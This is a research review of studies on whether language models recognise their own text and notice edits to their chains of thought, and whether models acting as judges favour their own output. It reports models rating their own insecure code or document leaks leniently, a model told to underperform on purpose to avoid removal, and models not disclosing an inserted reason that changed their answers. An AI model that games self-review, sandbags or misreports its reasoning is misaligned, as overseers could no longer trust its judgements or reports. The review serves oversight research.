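Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They added a condition in which they manipulated the text the model read and left its activations alone. Three open-weight models couldn't reliably distinguish this from manipulation of their activations, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. Singh and colleagues also argue that even a perfect score wouldn't prove introspection in a strong sense, because all of a model's answers come from its internal states, including ones nobody would call introspective, such as whether a film review is positive.

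On the current evidence, inference explains much of what these models do, and direct access is possible but unproven. But the experiments on injected thoughts are only indirect evidence about inserted words. They also leave out the Claude models with the strongest results, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations.

Both sides have evidence that models can carry a signal they don't report. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly concludes that models can detect injections better than they do with default prompts and training. As Singh and colleagues describe that work, adding a single learned vector to Gemma-3-27B greatly increased its reports of injections while leaving the underlying computation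 largely intact. A model's poor scores on questions about its own text are therefore only weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

It may not matter much which mechanism is right for reworded reasoning. Both compare a text with what the model would probably have written, so both respond to unlikely content, such as a random word ("bread") or a change of topic (haggis). A faithful paraphrase keeps the content, so it may not trigger either mechanism.

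When someone paraphrases the whole reasoning chain, the model computes new activations for the new text, and only those for the question stay the same. The model therefore also has few earlier predictions to compare the paraphrase against. After several sentences of textbook prose, it will probably predict more textbook prose, so later sentences of the paraphrase should match its predictions better. A single reworded step in an otherwise original chain might stand out more.

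### Comparing a chain with its paraphrase

Von Recum and colleagues compared a model's own chains of thought with faithful paraphrases, which is not the comparison behind the authorship vector or the entropy gap. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished originals from paraphrases almost perfectly. The researchers added a blank line to the end of each chain and took the activations there, so the difference is still present just before the model would start a new step.

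To separate authorship from tone, a second model would have to read the same chains, which no published study seems to have tried. It would take two reasoning models of similar ability but with different styles, here called A and B. Both would solve the same problems, and a third model would paraphrase their chains while keeping every expression of doubt. A and B would then each read all of the originals and paraphrases, and the researchers would train a separate probe on each reader's activations. For the chains that A wrote, the possible results would mean different things:

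| Result for A's chains | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither probe can separate originals from paraphrases | The earlier probe mostly picked up lost expressions of doubt |
| Both probes separate them equally well | Style that any reader could pick up |
| A's probe does better, but only when the paraphrase has higher perplexity for A | Familiar wording |
| A's probe does better even when the perplexities match | Something tied to authorship |

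The same pattern would have to appear in reverse for B's chains. Otherwise A might simply have activations that are easier to probe.

Even the last result wouldn't show that the signal affects reasoning. To test that, the researchers would have to steer A's activations on a paraphrase towards those on the original and let A finish the problem. If accuracy recovered, the signal would be part of the reason paraphrasing lowers accuracy, unless the steering vector had helped just by making A write "wait" more often. To rule that out, they would first need to remove the "wait" component from the vector, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with the components for "Yes" and "I".

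## Whether models judge their own text more favourably

Developers often have one language model grade the output of another, since models can grade far more text than people can. They use these judges to rank models on benchmarks, provide feedback in training and approve an AI agent's actions. A judge that favours its own text would skew the rankings and approve bad actions. It could favour its own text even if it can't identify that text when asked.

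Many studies have found that models rate their own text too highly. Most of the measured effect seems to come from models judging answers poorly when they can't answer the question themselves. Some larger models favour their own answers beyond that, for reasons that are less clear.

### The original experiment

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama-2-7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, which also contain summaries by people. Each model then saw its own summary of an article next to one by another model or a person. In one prompt it had to choose the better summary, and in another the one it had written. The researchers used the probability of each choice as a score and averaged it over both orders of the two summaries.

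All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. The researchers had no independent measure of which summaries were better, but they had indirect evidence of bias. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries a score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 agreed, then GPT-3.5 would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two scores would add up to 1. The actual scores added up to more than 1, so for at least some articles both models must have favoured their own summary.

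The judges' preferences also depended on the order of the two summaries. When the summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 89%, so Llama was mostly choosing by position.

To find out whether recognition drives the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their recognition. This held even when training and test used different news collections. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels. These copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so training on recognition didn't produce it.

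This is good evidence that recognition and preference go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. Training on recognition also made the models more confident in their choices generally. Both scores are based on confidence, so this alone could have moved them away from 0.5 together. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation.

### Bad judgement that looks like bias

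Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate justified preference from bias by using an independent verdict on which answer is better. For maths and code this is a correct solution or a set of tests, and for open-ended tasks it is the majority vote of other models. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Let $v_{\text{better}}$ be the judge's average vote for its own answer in those cases, and $v_{\text{worse}}$ its average vote for its own answer in the rest. Then:

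$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-a)\,v_{\text{worse}}}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{a\,(1-v_{\text{better}})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

In an invented example, a judge's own answer is better 60% of the time. The judge gives its own answer an average vote of 0.85 when that answer is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so its bias is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. This is the difference between the 67% of the vote it gives its own answers and the 60% of the time they are better.

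The two terms can cancel out. A judge that chooses at random, and whose own answers are better exactly half the time, has a bias of zero even though it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on $v_{\text{worse}}$, the vote for the judge's own answers when they are worse, because only those votes can be undeserved.

Even these votes may not show favouritism. A model that got a maths problem wrong will probably be bad at judging which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time.

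The control replaces the judge's answer with one from another model that also loses to the same rival answer. If the invented judge gives this answer a vote of 0.36, only 0.04 of the original 0.4 is self-preference, because the judge would have given the other 0.36 to any similarly bad answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 37,448 comparisons in total. The table shows results chosen to illustrate the range. The last column is what remains after subtracting the vote for the other model's losing answer.

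| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Translation | 42.4% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Code | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

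With the control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The paper's abstract and body describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. In the abstract, it is the share of total self-preference accounted for by the results that stay significant. In the body, it is the average share of measured self-preference that disappears with the control, leaving 10.4%.

The published results match the second description. Excluding the news summaries, the average relative drop across the 50 combinations of judge and task is 89.55%. In 16 of the 50, the drop is more than 100% because the judge voted for the other model's losing answer more than for its own. Counting those as 100% still leaves an average drop of about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

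The starting figure includes every vote for a worse answer, even those expected from random guessing, so it doesn't follow that models are 90% less biased than people thought. Most of the vote percentages in the table's third column are close to or below 50%, so it isn't surprising that much of this "self-preference" is guesswork.

The remaining self-preference is concentrated in certain models. Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 10 to 20 points in maths, code and knowledge questions, while Qwen2.5-3B never kept more than 3. The larger model's figures are based on only 20 to 50 wrong answers per task, because strong models make fewer mistakes. Still, several of the studies find more self-preference in larger models.

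The negative result for GPT-4 is weaker evidence against the original experiment than it seems. GPT-4 favoured its own worse summaries less than it favoured other models' worse summaries, but the control summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. These may have been better than GPT-4's even though both lost to the same rival, and GPT-4's preference may have reflected that difference in quality.

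### Recognition, familiarity or the same mistake

There are three main explanations for the remaining self-preference. The judge might recognise its own text and favour it for that reason. It might favour any text with low perplexity, which its own text usually has. Or it might repeat the mistake it made when answering, and so judge its own wrong answer to be correct.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that models favour their own text because it has low perplexity, meaning that it is more predictable to them. They had eight models judge the same pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of bias, and it was the highest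 of the eight models.

Differences in quality can also distort that measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. A judge that favoured the qualities that usually make GPT-4's answers better, such as more detail, would show a similar gap even if it had no preference for its own text.

To test whether familiarity explains the bias, one study grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. Most of the models favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most also treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally. If authorship mattered in itself, they should have favoured their own. However, the analysis used older open models such as Vicuna-13B and left out GPT-4, whose perplexities weren't available, so it doesn't explain GPT-4's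 bias, which was the largest in the study.

Later results suggest that perplexity is only a small part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges' choices between answers in different languages had correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, enough to account for 9 to 16% of the variation.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, compares familiarity and recognition directly. Its judges answer yes or no to each criterion in a list, called a *rubric*. For the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, each criterion is whether a program passes a test, which the researchers could check by running the program. Looking only at failed tests, they measured how often a judge wrongly said the program had passed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for unrelated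 models' programs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of 20. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.8. Other judges showed no bias or a bias against their own output. On HealthBench, where the criteria concern medical advice and are more subjective, Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, so it was stricter with its own answers.

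For nine open-weight judges, the researchers also calculated the combined ratio within groups of similar perplexity, and separately for outputs that the judge did and didn't label as its own. IFEval, the third benchmark, tests whether models follow simple instructions such as "no commas".

| Benchmark | Quarter with lowest perplexity | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it didn't claim |
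|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If low perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1 among texts with equally low perplexity. On LiveCodeBench, it didn't do so in the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. But that quarter is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may still have had the lowest perplexity within it. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be useful.

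Self-recognition makes a bigger difference. On LiveCodeBench, judges were lenient with programs they claimed as their own and strict with the rest, but on IFEval the difference was small enough to be noise.

The table doesn't show that claiming to have written a program makes a judge more lenient. Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim whichever answer they think is best, so a judge that wrongly believes a program works might both pass it and claim it for that reason.

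Repeated mistakes could also explain much of GPT-5's very large ratio. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes a program that fails a test. As a judge, it will probably misread the problem in the same way and pass the program. A weaker model's program may fail the same test because of an obvious bug, which GPT-5 easily detects.

Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5 favoured its own programs because a strong model's errors are subtle, by using only tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's. This makes the difficulty of the test an unlikely explanation, but the two programs could have failed because of different errors, and GPT-5 would mainly miss the kind it makes itself.

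Different models share some blind spots. On tests that every model's program had failed, judges from five model families agreed more than chance would predict, so they wrongly passed some of the same programs. This limits what a panel of judges can do. A majority vote by these five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4, still above 1. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that judges also favour models that function similarly to them. Either shared mistakes or familiar style could explain this.

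Roytburg and colleagues came closest to holding the mistake constant, in a check that used only control answers with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. The main remaining difference was the reasoning. Averaged over maths, code and knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B still gave their own version 12 to 13 points more of the vote, and Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 8 points more. None of the other eight judges favoured its own version. For those three models, agreeing with the final answer doesn't fully explain the preference. They might favour their own wording, or find their own wrong steps more convincing than another model's.

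### Changing the words without changing the answer

Editing the answers is another way to separate these explanations. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave five models multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct.

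DeepSeek-V3, the most capable of the five models, gave itself a win rate of 73%, but its true rate was 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with whether it recognised the answer as its own.

The researchers then had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. People who compared 500 of the edited answers with the originals rated them equal in quality. Yet the judges recognised their own answers less often and voted for their own wrong answers less often. When other models judged the same edited pairs, their votes changed much less, so the edits hadn't simply made the answers worse.

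Mahbub and Feng attribute this to weaker recognition, but a preference for low-perplexity text would explain it just as well. They chose small edits because these raise a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. If judges favour familiar text, swapping in a synonym should therefore lower the score an answer gets from its author more than the score it gets from another judge, even if neither can tell who wrote it.

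In the next test, each judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more than before the paraphrase, even though matching the styles should have removed the preference altogether.

A preference for familiar style does not easily explain this, whether the judge responds to low perplexity or to recognisable wording, because the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more familiar and so more attractive. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once both answers sound alike, the judge picks the one it agrees with and also identifies it as its own. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's case, since the judge was rewording an argument for an option it had rejected.

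They also swapped the explanations, so that the judge saw the option it had chosen with its rival's reasoning, and the rival's correct option with reasoning the judge had written for that option. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the rival's option, so their own reasoning partly outweighed their earlier choice. The two weaker models became more likely to stick with their wrong option when it came with the rival's reasoning.

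This result comes the closest of these to showing a preference for one's own reasoning. But it doesn't separate style from content, because an explanation the judge wrote probably also uses arguments the judge finds convincing. The explanations were short justifications of a chosen option, not chains of thought written while working out the answer.

So both wording and agreement seem to matter, and removing one doesn't remove the effect of the other. A judge can't ignore agreement completely, since judging an answer means comparing it with what one believes to be true.

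### Leniency in the model's own turn

All of these studies show the judge its own text as an unlabelled answer in the user's message, but an AI agent that reviews its own work usually sees it in its own earlier turn. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects ratings. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared, so neither its style nor its quality could explain a different rating.

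In the baseline, the user showed the model a piece of code or an agent's action in a new conversation, and the model rated how correct or risky it was. In the second version, the same text appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same response.

The ten models tested were often more lenient when the action they were rating appeared in their own turn. In one test, hidden instructions in a code repository had led a model to write insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve that code when the code appeared to be its own. In a simulation where an agent leaks confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the action appeared in its own turn. Ratings also moved in the opposite direction, but large shifts of that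 kind were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason more before rating didn't consistently help.

Telling the model who wrote the code had little effect. When the researchers left the code in the user's message and changed only the stated author, from the model itself to another model, average ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale.

This conflicts with some other studies of labels. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary had their own label, but their preferences didn't clearly change on CNN/DailyMail. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* had models judge selections that carried no trace of any model's style. Without labels, self-preference wasn't significant after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness. With labels, in one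 set of scores, a judge's own selections averaged 5.16 under its own label and 4.60 under another model's. The gap was nearly the same for other models' selections, which averaged 5.09 and 4.52.

Labels may affect a model's judgements partly because the model favours the name it has been told is its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match company and model names with good and bad words. GPT-4o showed no clear preference between "GPT" and "Gemini" when nothing in the prompt identified it. When it was told that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its matches favoured GPT, and when it was told that it was Gemini, almost none did. The preference follows the identity given in the prompt, so it does not come from recognising text. It might carry over to labelled summaries, where the judge has little other basis for choosing. Security flaws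 in code are more definite to assess, which could explain why labels had so little effect in the study by Khullar and colleagues, but no study has tested this.

Authorship mattered in their results as well as position. In most of their tests, the leniency was much stronger when the model had actually written the text in its turn, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. They conclude that the models must recognise their own output in some way.

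That is surprising, because St. Amand and colleagues found that models are near chance at identifying their own text in this position. The two findings are compatible if the recognition is implicit. G. and Lindsey's models, for example, were more confident when processing their own answers. Such a signal could make a judge more lenient without making it better at answering questions about authorship, but nobody has yet tested whether it does.

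### Why tests with fixed examples miss the bias

Developers who want to know whether a model can review its own code often test every model on the same set of example patches, written by people or other models. Placing these patches in the model's turn makes them look like its own work, but they are still off-policy.

Khullar and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They had GPT-5 write fixes for real software bugs and ran the projects' tests to see which fixes worked. They then used AUROC to measure how well a judge's ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so guessing gives 0.5.

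| Judge of GPT-5's fixes | Where the fix appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | User's message | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5's previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | Same response as the rating | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude's previous turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same response as the rating | 0.99 |

GPT-5 judged its own fixes almost perfectly when they appeared in a new conversation, but clearly worse when they appeared in its own turn. Its ratings rose more there for broken fixes than for working ones, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't fully correct the problem. Claude judged the same fixes equally well in both formats because it hadn't written them.

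A developer who tested a judge only on other models' code would therefore expect a score of 0.99 but might get 0.89 in use. The comparison is imperfect because it changes the judge rather than the author, and Claude may be less prone to this bias. But similar tests with other pairs of models found a difference in the same direction.

The size of the bias also depends on the task. In a set of 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, which included phishing emails and fake malware warnings, models judged actions noticeably more leniently when the actions appeared in their own turn, even though the models had written none of them. A test with fixed examples would have caught some of the bias on this task. The effect was weaker and less consistent on simple questions with fixed answers.

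Khullar and colleagues recommend copying an action into a new conversation before asking a model to rate it. This removes the effect of the action's position in the conversation, but not the self-preference that other studies found in the same format. Using a different model as the judge would avoid more of the problem, but would not help with mistakes that both models make.

### Leniency towards a model's own reasoning

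A model that is reasoning also, in a sense, judges its own text within its own turn, because it must either build on the previous step or correct it. If the same leniency applies there, the model should question its own steps too rarely and be stricter with steps from other sources. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar finding, in which models corrected errors from outside sources but not the same errors in their own output.

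However, this leniency does not explain well why paraphrasing does damage. If it were the cause, a model should become more suspicious once someone else had reworded its reasoning, but Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt became rarer. The paraphrase might have removed some leniency while its assertive tone suppressed doubt even more, but nothing in the results requires this.

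Inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning is a better way to look for the effect. The models in that study usually noticed and corrected a wrong step from an outside model, but they might have been slower to notice the same mistake in a step they had written themselves. To test this, researchers could collect wrong steps from two models on the same problem and insert both versions at the same point in each model's reasoning. If each model corrected the other's version more often than its own, it would be treating its own reasoning more leniently.

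## Whether models notice edits to their chain of thought

If a model judges its own reasoning more leniently than someone else's, some part of its processing must distinguish the two. The most direct test is to edit a model's chain of thought and ask the model whether it was edited. In the main study that did this, models mostly did little better than guessing unless the edit was absurd. This makes it less likely that recognition explains the lower accuracy after a paraphrase. However, the study covers only four open-weight models, and it measures what they report rather than how the edits affect them.

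### Six edits and four models

Napa and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which come from four companies. The models worked on 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), 200 questions from a range of subjects (MMLU-Pro) and 30 competition maths problems (AIME 2025).

The researchers edited a random half of the models' chains of thought, then put each chain back into its model's turn as a prefill. They told the model in the prompt that someone might or might not have modified the chain. The model had to answer yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%.

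In one version, the model received a complete chain and then judged it. In another, it received only the first half, finished the reasoning itself, and gave its verdict along with its answer. In the second version, the model was also told to point out any suspicious passages as it reasoned, but the score depended only on the verdict in the last line, so the results can't show exactly when a model noticed something.

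In a separate test, the researchers edited every chain, told the model what kind of edit they had made, and asked where it was.

| Edit | Verdict after a complete chain | Verdict after finishing a half chain | Finding the edit (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Usually the best results | Similar or worse | 42.5 to 89.5% |
| Replace the text with another model's reasoning on the same problem | Slightly above chance at best | Often below chance | Not tested |
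| Delete the last half | Mostly not significantly above chance, except on AIME | Not tested | Not tested |
| Paraphrase everything so far | Not tested | Often below chance | Not tested |
| Paraphrase one step | Not tested | Not tested | Low single digits |
| Delete one step | Not tested | Not tested | Low single digits |

Without the warning, the models detected edits at chance rates and didn't comment on anything odd even when half the chain was missing or another model had written all of it.

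It is surprising that models did poorly at noticing a missing half, because a chain that breaks off in the middle should look incomplete. Perhaps many of these chains had already reached an answer by then, and the rest was only rechecking.

Models rarely picked out a single reworded step from the original steps around it. In one of the few successes, Kimi had used the words "This means" for each answer option. The paraphrase changed one of these to "Option D suggests", and Kimi picked it out because it broke the pattern. Any attentive reader could have used this stylistic cue without knowing how Kimi usually writes.

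The inserted sentence was much easier to find because it was always about the Amazon rainforest. When the researchers replaced it with one related to the problem that didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy on the yes/no question fell well below chance.

### What an accuracy near 50% can hide

A model that always answered "no" would score about 50% here. A model that scores well below that must either flag untouched chains more often than edited ones or fail to give a verdict in the required format. The overall accuracy doesn't show which happened.

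The false alarms are at least plausible for paraphrases, because a model looking for tampering might find its own hesitant, repetitive reasoning more suspicious than a tidy version of it.

Results slightly above chance are ambiguous too. A model would score 60% if it caught 20% of the edits with no false alarms, but also if it caught 60% of the edits and wrongly flagged 40% of the untouched chains. The first model misses most edits but is reliable when it reports one, while the second is mostly guessing.

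Another limitation is that GPT-OSS-120B wrote the paraphrases for all four models, including itself. For GPT-OSS-120B, the "foreign" text was therefore its own rewording, which may have been harder to notice.

### Own chains against other models' chains

Napa and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with chains that other models had written, to test whether models are better at spotting changes to their own chains.

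On MMLU-Pro, no model showed a significant difference, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on other models' chains. The researchers conclude that models have a general ability to spot oddities in reasoning but no special understanding of their own style. They take this as evidence that the self-recognition earlier studies found for finished answers may not extend to chains of thought.

The results are compatible with that conclusion but support it only weakly. The comparison used only two edits, deleting the last half and inserting the sentence about the Amazon. A sentence about a rainforest stands out in a statistics problem whoever wrote the rest, and so does a missing ending, so knowing one's own style would hardly help a model notice either. A paraphrase would have been a much better test, but the comparison didn't include one.

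The samples are also small, and each model judged each question only once. With 200 questions per condition and accuracy near 50%, two scores must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and the true gap must be about 14 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. On the 30 AIME problems, even a 20-point gap wouldn't be significant.

When detection is weak, a difference between a model's accuracy on its own chains and on others' is even harder to find. Suppose a model scores 57% on its own chains and guesses on all others, scoring 50%. Its ability would be entirely specific to its own reasoning, but the gap would be only 7 points and the test would probably miss it. Accuracy was higher for the inserted sentence, which leaves more room for a difference, but style matters least for that edit.

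The prompts for the two conditions also differed in wording. One referred to "your chain of thought", while the other said that another model had written the chain, which could make a model more critical. On at least one of the other question sets, DeepSeek was much better at noticing the inserted sentence in other models' chains than in its own. If it had a special sense of its own style, the opposite would be expected. The wording of the prompt might explain this result, or the sentence might have been easier to see in the other models' chains.

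The trials in which researchers replaced a model's whole chain are better evidence about self-recognition, because the model had to tell its own reasoning from another model's on the same problem. It mostly couldn't, which agrees with the finding by St. Amand and colleagues that models are near chance at recognising a single text in their own turn.

Even some of the successes in these trials had little to do with style. Qwen twice noticed a replacement because the reasoning supported one answer option but gave the letter of another. The model that wrote the chain had probably seen the options in a different order. Any reader could have found the mismatch by comparing the chain with the question.

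There is no good evidence that these four models recognise their own reasoning style, and there is some evidence that they can't report it when asked. Closed frontier models, which the study did not include, may be different. Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning into the visible part of Claude's replies and found that Claude models were much more likely to detect it when a different model had reworded it, so style seems to be a cue for them.

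### Why contradictions stand out

Napa and colleagues cite only one earlier study of whether models detect edits to their chains of thought, an informal one from November 2025 on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Its researchers stopped after preliminary results, but they tried some edits that Napa and colleagues did not.

Researchers first tested edits unrelated to the model's task. They cut maths solutions in half, then deleted or inserted random tokens, removed sentences, or reworded the latest sentence. The models continued from the edited text and reported at the end whether anyone had modified their reasoning. The detection rate rose with the number of changes but stayed below 50% even when there were many. Removed sentences were harder to notice than deleted or inserted tokens, probably because reasoning chains are repetitive and a missing sentence does little damage.

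When asked which sentence had been reworded, R1 and GPT-OSS did about as well as chance. As a control, the researchers replaced a sentence with "I'm a pirate!" R1 reported tampering in 42% of these cases and GPT-OSS in 1.4%. R1 picked the pirate sentence as the most suspicious 57% of the time, so it sometimes found the odd sentence but still answered that nobody had modified its reasoning.

GPT-OSS may have scored low partly because it misinterpreted the task. The researchers had great difficulty finding a prompt that got it to treat its reasoning as something a user could change.

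R1 flagged other edits more often when they contradicted its instructions. In one test, the system prompt told R1 to be a harmful medical assistant, warned that someone might tamper with its thoughts, and told it to call out any tampering. Halfway through R1's reasoning, the researchers inserted a thought about giving accurate and ethical advice. R1 reported tampering in 38% of cases with the insertion, and falsely reported it in 2% of cases without one. The insertion only reduced harmful answers from 100% to 92%.

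A contradiction is easier to notice than a paraphrase because the model can check it against the unedited instructions in the prompt and the earlier reasoning that follows them. A faithful paraphrase agrees with the instructions, the question and the surrounding steps, so the model could detect it only from the wording.

However, R1 may have been reacting to the contradiction rather than the insertion. It was instructed to be harmful and to reject foreign thoughts, so calling an ethical thought "tampering" also followed those instructions. The 2% false alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because the untouched chains rarely if ever contained such a thought. A proper control would use ethical thoughts that R1 generated itself. If R1 called those tampering just as often, it wouldn't be detecting edits.

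Another test in the same study suggests that conflict alone can produce reports of tampering. To get R1 to answer incorrectly on purpose, the researchers told it that they would remove it if it performed too well. R1's rate of false tampering reports rose from 0.1% to 20% before they had edited anything. It often worked out the right answer, became confused about which wrong one to give, and blamed its confusion on tampering.

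### Edits that work without a report

An edit can change a model's reasoning even if the model never reports it, because the edited words are part of the input for every later prediction. Von Recum and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy dropped after paraphrasing, without the burst of doubt that followed most other edits.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both whether inserted reasoning changes a model's answer and whether the model reports its influence. They asked three open-weight models for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted into the model's reasoning a thought that it should leave that item out, giving either a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, or a hostile one,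 that the model hates humans. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Reason inserted | Lists that still had the item | Replies that gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |
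| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an insertion, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists. The two reasons changed Qwen3-235B's lists about equally, but the model reported the mild one four times as often. Its reports therefore depended heavily on the reason's content and very little on how strongly the reason affected the list.

This shows that a model's account of its reasoning can leave out a sentence that changed the answer. It isn't quite a test of detection, because a reply counted as disclosure only if the model presented the inserted reason as its own. A model that attributed the reason to someone else would have counted as not disclosing it.

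A model that can recognise unhelpful reasoning may still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave R1-distilled models a question together with reasoning about a different question. When asked whether the reasoning addressed the right question, most of the models usually answered correctly. But when the same reasoning appeared at the start of their own chain of thought, they tended to continue with the wrong topic, and their accuracy fell sharply. With short insertions, larger models returned to the question less successfully than smaller ones, although they were generally better at identifying unhelpful reasoning when asked.

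An edit can also affect a model's predictions without the model mentioning it in its reply. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. In all 19 models tested, the text after a swap was more surprising to the model than its normal answers were, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Some models remarked on the strange word but typically attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Nobody had asked the models about tampering, so the 0.1% figure isn't comparable with those from the yes/no tests. The edits were also far cruder than a paraphrase, and they were made to the answer rather than the chain of thought.

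The gap may arise partly because the two responses depend on different internal signals. When G. and Lindsey repeated their haggis swap using only the component along the directions for surprise and entropy, the model's answer about whether its reply was prefilled didn't change. The remaining component reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore become less confident after an edit and still answer "no" when asked whether its text was edited.

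The studies of paraphrasing and of detection have no models in common, so it is unknown whether noticing a paraphrase affects accuracy. To find out, researchers could have a model finish a paraphrased chain of thought and give its answer, then ask it whether anyone had changed its reasoning. Asking earlier might make the model check its work more carefully. If accuracy dropped as much when the model said "no" as when it said "yes", noticing the edit would not be the cause of the drop.

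## How models react to words inserted in their earlier turns

To find out whether noticing an edit changes what a model does next, researchers need to measure both in the same trial. Wang and colleagues did this with eight models, using opinions on trivial matters instead of chains of reasoning. They inserted text in the model's turn, recorded whether the model then agreed with it, and afterward asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude models noticed another model's wording fairly often, but that wording barely changed their final answers, which depended mostly on the opinion in the inserted text.

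### Questions with a stable answer

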